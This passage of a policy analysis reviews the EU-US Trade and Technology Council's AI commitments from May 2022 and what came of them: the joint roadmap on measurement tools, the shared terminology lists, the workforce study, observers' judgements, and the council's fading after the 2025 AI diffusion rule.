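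No crisis forced the two sides in the AI sub-group to settle on a measure of bias or robustness by a certain date. Even if officials had agreed on one in Paris, they could not have required a company to use it, because the AI Act was still a proposal and the NIST framework was voluntary. The war may also have drawn some attention away from AI. Schneider-Petsinger writes that urgent cooperation on Russia "pushed more future-oriented issues to the sidelines", though the groups still made progress on several of them.

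AI did figure in the sanctions, and Singh names it with semiconductors and quantum computing among the technologies that the US and its allies wanted to deny Russia. Denying Russia these technologies was a far simpler aim than agreeing on how to test an AI system, and governments already had customs officers and licensing offices to pursue it.

A fairer comparison for the AI sub-group is the export control group in January 2022, when the latter had a work programme, some new contacts and no results. Those contacts became useful once governments urgently wanted an agreement. The contacts between AI experts could become useful in the same way, but in May 2022 governments had no comparable reason to hurry to agree on AI.

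## How observers judged the technology outcomes, and what was delivered

### Reactions in May 2022

Technology companies had asked for somewhat more than they got. On 29 April 2022, the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE and the US congressman Jerry McNerney issued *Transatlantic cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a statement urging negotiators to align AI standards, set common principles for assessing AI risks and address the shortage of AI skills. The AI paragraphs of the Council's joint statement offered work towards the first two but no measure on skills.

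BSA (2022), a trade association for software companies, nonetheless called the planned roadmap "a particularly positive development" and said it had been advocating such tools around the world. BSA had already published its own framework for managing bias in AI, so it was partly welcoming an approach it already promoted.

Sebastien Krier, an AI policy expert at Stanford University, told Science|Business that the outcome "goes a bit further than broad high-level commitments" (*EU and US edge closer together on AI*, 2022). He said measurement tools would give practical ways to check error rates or test whether a system is fair. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington think tank, told the same publication that the TTC should "draw red lines" around uses such as facial surveillance and prohibit them. He also wanted more dialogue between Congress and the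 European Parliament.

Krier and Rotenberg could both be right, since better measurement would not stop a government from using a system that Rotenberg thought nobody should use. Critics of facial recognition, for example, might worry more about a very accurate system than an inaccurate one.

Three days after the meeting, three Atlantic Council fellows assessed its technology results as a whole. Frances Burwell found the deliverables "far from groundbreaking" but saw solid progress in identifying areas for cooperation, including the definition and measurement of trustworthy AI. Burwell also counted the new community of officials and experts as a major result in itself.

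Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the US mission to the EU, argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech would always stop Washington from going as far as Europe against harmful but legal speech on online platforms. He also thought the passage on surveillance was bland. The co-chairs had agreed that surveillance must comply with international human rights law, but they had not addressed the harder question of what compliance requires. The EU and the US had argued over that for a decade in their talks on data transfers, which they kept outside the TTC.

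Tyson Barker, a former State Department adviser, was more hopeful. Barker expected the TTC to turn to China next, and saw the EU and US converging on a long-term effort to counter Chinese industrial policy in AI and other technologies.

### The roadmap of December 2022

The co-chairs had promised only a draft of the roadmap for their next meeting. At that meeting, near Washington on 5 December 2022, they issued what they called a first version. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), dated 1 December, has three strands of work, each with its own expert group.

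In the first strand, on terminology, experts would compare how EU, US and international documents use words such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness", and then work out shared meanings.

The second covers standards and tools. The two sides would look for international AI standards of interest to both, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management, and encourage their experts to help write them. They would also build the shared hub of metrics and methods promised in May, which anyone could consult online for free. The experts would have to agree on selection criteria before adding a metric.

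The third strand, monitoring risks, went beyond the May commitments. The two sides planned a tracker of existing and emerging AI risks, based on records of incidents and harm, and would add new ones as they appeared, including risks from interactions between AI systems. They also wanted compatible tests, but the roadmap acknowledges that accuracy scores are not enough to judge whether a system is fit to use, because that depends on where people use it and what happens when it fails. The roadmap also mentions the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems", which the May text does not mention.

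The two sides acknowledged in the roadmap that they "may have different views" on who should assess risks, whether companies should be legally required to set up a risk management system, and how to balance binding and voluntary rules. The roadmap did not resolve these differences, and it states that including a metric in the hub "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties".

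The document was thin as a work plan, with no budget and no dates for its short-term or long-term objectives. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, called it a welcome initiative in Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022) but said its objectives on standards "lack concreteness". Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, was more positive and took it as confirmation that the two sides meant to set global standards together.

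Margrethe Vestager had said in November that companies should eventually be able to comply with both regimes using a "single set of tools". The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted to go further, to mutual recognition, which the roadmap does not promise. Under mutual recognition, each side would accept tests done to the common standard as meeting its own requirements.

European and American consumer groups raised more basic objections. Most had taken no part in the consultation on the roadmap, although the co-chairs had promised in May to include civil society's views. The groups also pointed out that the roadmap does not specify who should evaluate an AI system. A company that tests its own product has an interest in passing it, so they wanted independent assessors, at least for higher-risk systems.

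Their other main worry was that officials would define terms that legislators and courts should define. EU product safety law already defines "safety" and "risk", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of EU law. If the TTC settled on a narrow meaning of "bias" while the AI Act was still under negotiation, the law might cover fewer kinds of discrimination. The groups liked the idea of a risk tracker, which they thought could help regulators decide which uses to classify as high-risk. They were warier of the hub, because a similar collection run by the OECD contained many metrics that AI companies had developed.

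The objection about independent testing was strong, but the TTC could hardly have resolved it. Decisions about who must test what belonged in the AI Act, and the Commission's proposal already let many providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems.

### What became of the other commitments

The public record shows that the two sides completed three of the seven AI commitments they made at Paris-Saclay.

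| Commitment of May 2022 | Public record of delivery |
|---|---|
| Joint roadmap | Issued in December 2022 |
| Shared hub of metrics and methods | Planned again in December 2022; no trace of a working hub |
| Interoperable terminology | 65 terms in May 2023; expanded in April 2024 |
| Expert exchange on the OECD Recommendation | No trace of a dedicated meeting |
| Study of AI and the workforce | Published in December 2022 |
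| Project on privacy-enhancing technologies | Subject chosen in December 2022; no trace of a launch |
| Work on social scoring | No trace of a published survey or a joint account of the risks |

The co-chairs of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council released the first list of AI terms, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, at their fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. For most of the 65 terms, the list gives a European definition, an American definition and a final version. The experts merged the two definitions of "data poisoning", an attack that corrupts the data a system learns from. For "profiling", they adopted the definition in the EU's data protection law.

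The experts did not aim for complete harmonisation, and they left out any term that legislators on either side were still defining. This partly addressed the consumer groups' worry about pre-empting the law, but it also excluded some of the terms for which a shared definition would have mattered most.

A public call for comments in the autumn of 2023 brought 34 contributions. The experts added 13 terms and amended 24 for the second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which came out at the sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Another 24 of the original terms had drawn no comment, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. With so few contributions, the lack of comment could equally mean that hardly anyone had looked at those terms. Three of the six experts named in the new edition worked for NIST, and none worked for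 a consumer organisation.

The lists are competent work, but they don't set out how to measure the terms they define. The second edition defines accuracy as the closeness of estimates to "the exact or true values", but a tester could not use this to decide which errors to count or how many are too many. Its definition of an "AI system" comes from the OECD, and the final AI Act closely follows the same text. The common wording for the term that determines what the law covers therefore came from the OECD rather than the Council.

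In December 2022 the co-chairs were still aiming to build the hub. By May 2023 the three expert groups were at work, and the Council reported that they had mapped each side's part in writing AI standards. The tracker had become a planned "catalogue of existing and emergent risks", which would include the risks of generative AI. The AI passages of the co-chairs' last joint statement, from Leuven, mention neither the hub nor the catalogue.

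The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024), a factsheet of the TTC's milestones, also omits both. The omission alone proves little, because the factsheet leaves out the terminology lists too, and those do exist. Digital Policy Alert's *Initiatives on AI and emerging technologies*, a timeline of policy events, records a report on the roadmap in January 2024, so officials may have done more than their joint statements show. But a public online hub should be easy to find, and the most likely explanation is that nobody built it.

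The European Commission and the US president's Council of Economic Advisers wrote *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces*, which the White House published on 5 December 2022. It contains the two promised case studies, on hiring and warehousing. *A high-level view of the impact of AI on the workforce*, a review by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, summarises their findings. In hiring, AI could save recruiters and applicants time but could introduce bias at nearly every stage. In warehousing, value added in the US and five European countries had tended to grow faster than workers' earnings. One possible reason was that companies used software to monitor workers closely and push them harder, while the workers knew little about how the software operated.

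The study recommends investment in retraining, better-equipped regulators, and incentives for AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. Bruegel found these recommendations sensible but very general, and noted that the study mentions the AI Act only in passing. The study came out five days after ChatGPT was released, so parts of it dated quickly.

The EU and US were supposed to launch a privacy project by December 2022. By then they had chosen one, a pilot to assess privacy-enhancing technologies and artificially generated data in health and medicine, but the Trade and Technology Council described it as something they "will work on". The project does not appear in the AI passages of the Council's 2023 and 2024 statements. The work may have moved to an AI research arrangement that the two sides signed in January 2023, since health was one of its five fields.

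The Commission's survey of social scoring produced even fewer visible results. The EU banned the practice on its own in the AI Act, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, which was closer to what Rotenberg had wanted from the TTC. An appendix to the roadmap summarises three of the four initiatives that the experts were supposed to compare, which may have partly fulfilled the plan for an expert exchange.

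The arrangement on AI research gave some substance to the co-chairs' loose promise in May 2022 to explore collaboration. Fifteen months later, though, the Council was reporting agreed milestones in fields such as extreme weather rather than findings. Two other results, both concerning the most capable AI systems, had not been promised. At Luleå, the two sides began work on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, which they then took to the G7. At Leuven, the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, which worked on testing advanced models, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on subjects including benchmarks and risks.

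### Later assessments

Early in 2023, researchers still thought the TTC was useful but doubted how much it could do. *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (Jeanmaire, 2023) called it an important platform whose impact was "ultimately limited by its non-binding nature". *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy* (Csernatoni, 2023) valued it as a place for officials to get to know each other, even if the results were not always as concrete or quick as people had hoped. Schneider-Petsinger had noted the month before that success was hard even to define because the forum had no signed agreement to measure it against.

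The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, called cooperation on international AI standards a "key litmus test" of whether the TTC could deliver. The TTC did poorly on that test. Its co-chairs could point to a common standard for charging electric lorries, but they named no AI standard that their work had produced or changed in the AI passages of their Leuven statement.

Interviews by Institut Montaigne suggest some reasons. Frequent ministerial meetings put officials under pressure to show results, some of them cosmetic. European specialists in climate and industry often faced American generalists from the State Department, and one European official recalled "politically correct statements, but little substantive progress". The AI experts had less of this problem because NIST sent people who worked on measurement, but neither side had to use the experts' work.

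Science|Business reported at the time of the TTC's Leuven meeting in 2024 that the G7, the Council of Europe and Britain's AI Safety Summit were also working on AI. It added that some people expected the meeting to be the TTC's last because Donald Trump might return to the White House.

### The AI diffusion rule and the end of the meetings

The clearest sign of the TTC's limits came in January 2025, when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued new export controls on advanced AI chips and AI models, known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule gave ten EU countries, including France and Germany, fairly free access to American chips and put the other 17 in a second tier with tighter limits. Institut Montaigne notes that the TTC did not prevent the US from acting alone. It reports that some European officials saw the decision as realistic, because the US cared more about staying ahead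 of China in AI than about treating the EU as one partner. Barker had expected worry about China to bring the two sides together on AI, but in this case it led the US to treat EU countries differently.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it, partly because of the damage to relations with countries in the second tier.

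That same month Institut Montaigne described the TTC as "effectively defunct", although neither side had formally ended it. Leuven appears to have been the last ministerial meeting, and in 2026 there is no public sign of another or of a successor to the TTC. When the EU and the US negotiated tariffs in the summer of 2025, Ursula von der Leyen and Trump settled the outline between themselves. Some technical work may have continued after the meetings stopped. At Leuven the two sides said they intended to extend their semiconductor arrangements for three years, which would take them into 2027.

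The EU and the US still regulate AI separately. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027. NIST's final framework, published in January 2023, remains voluntary. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. It had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. There is no public sign that the dialogue with the EU's AI Office has continued.

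At least one official body has used the joint terminology. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites the first edition for the meaning of "accountability". In the EU, companies will have to follow the AI Act's definitions, even if the joint list defines a term differently.
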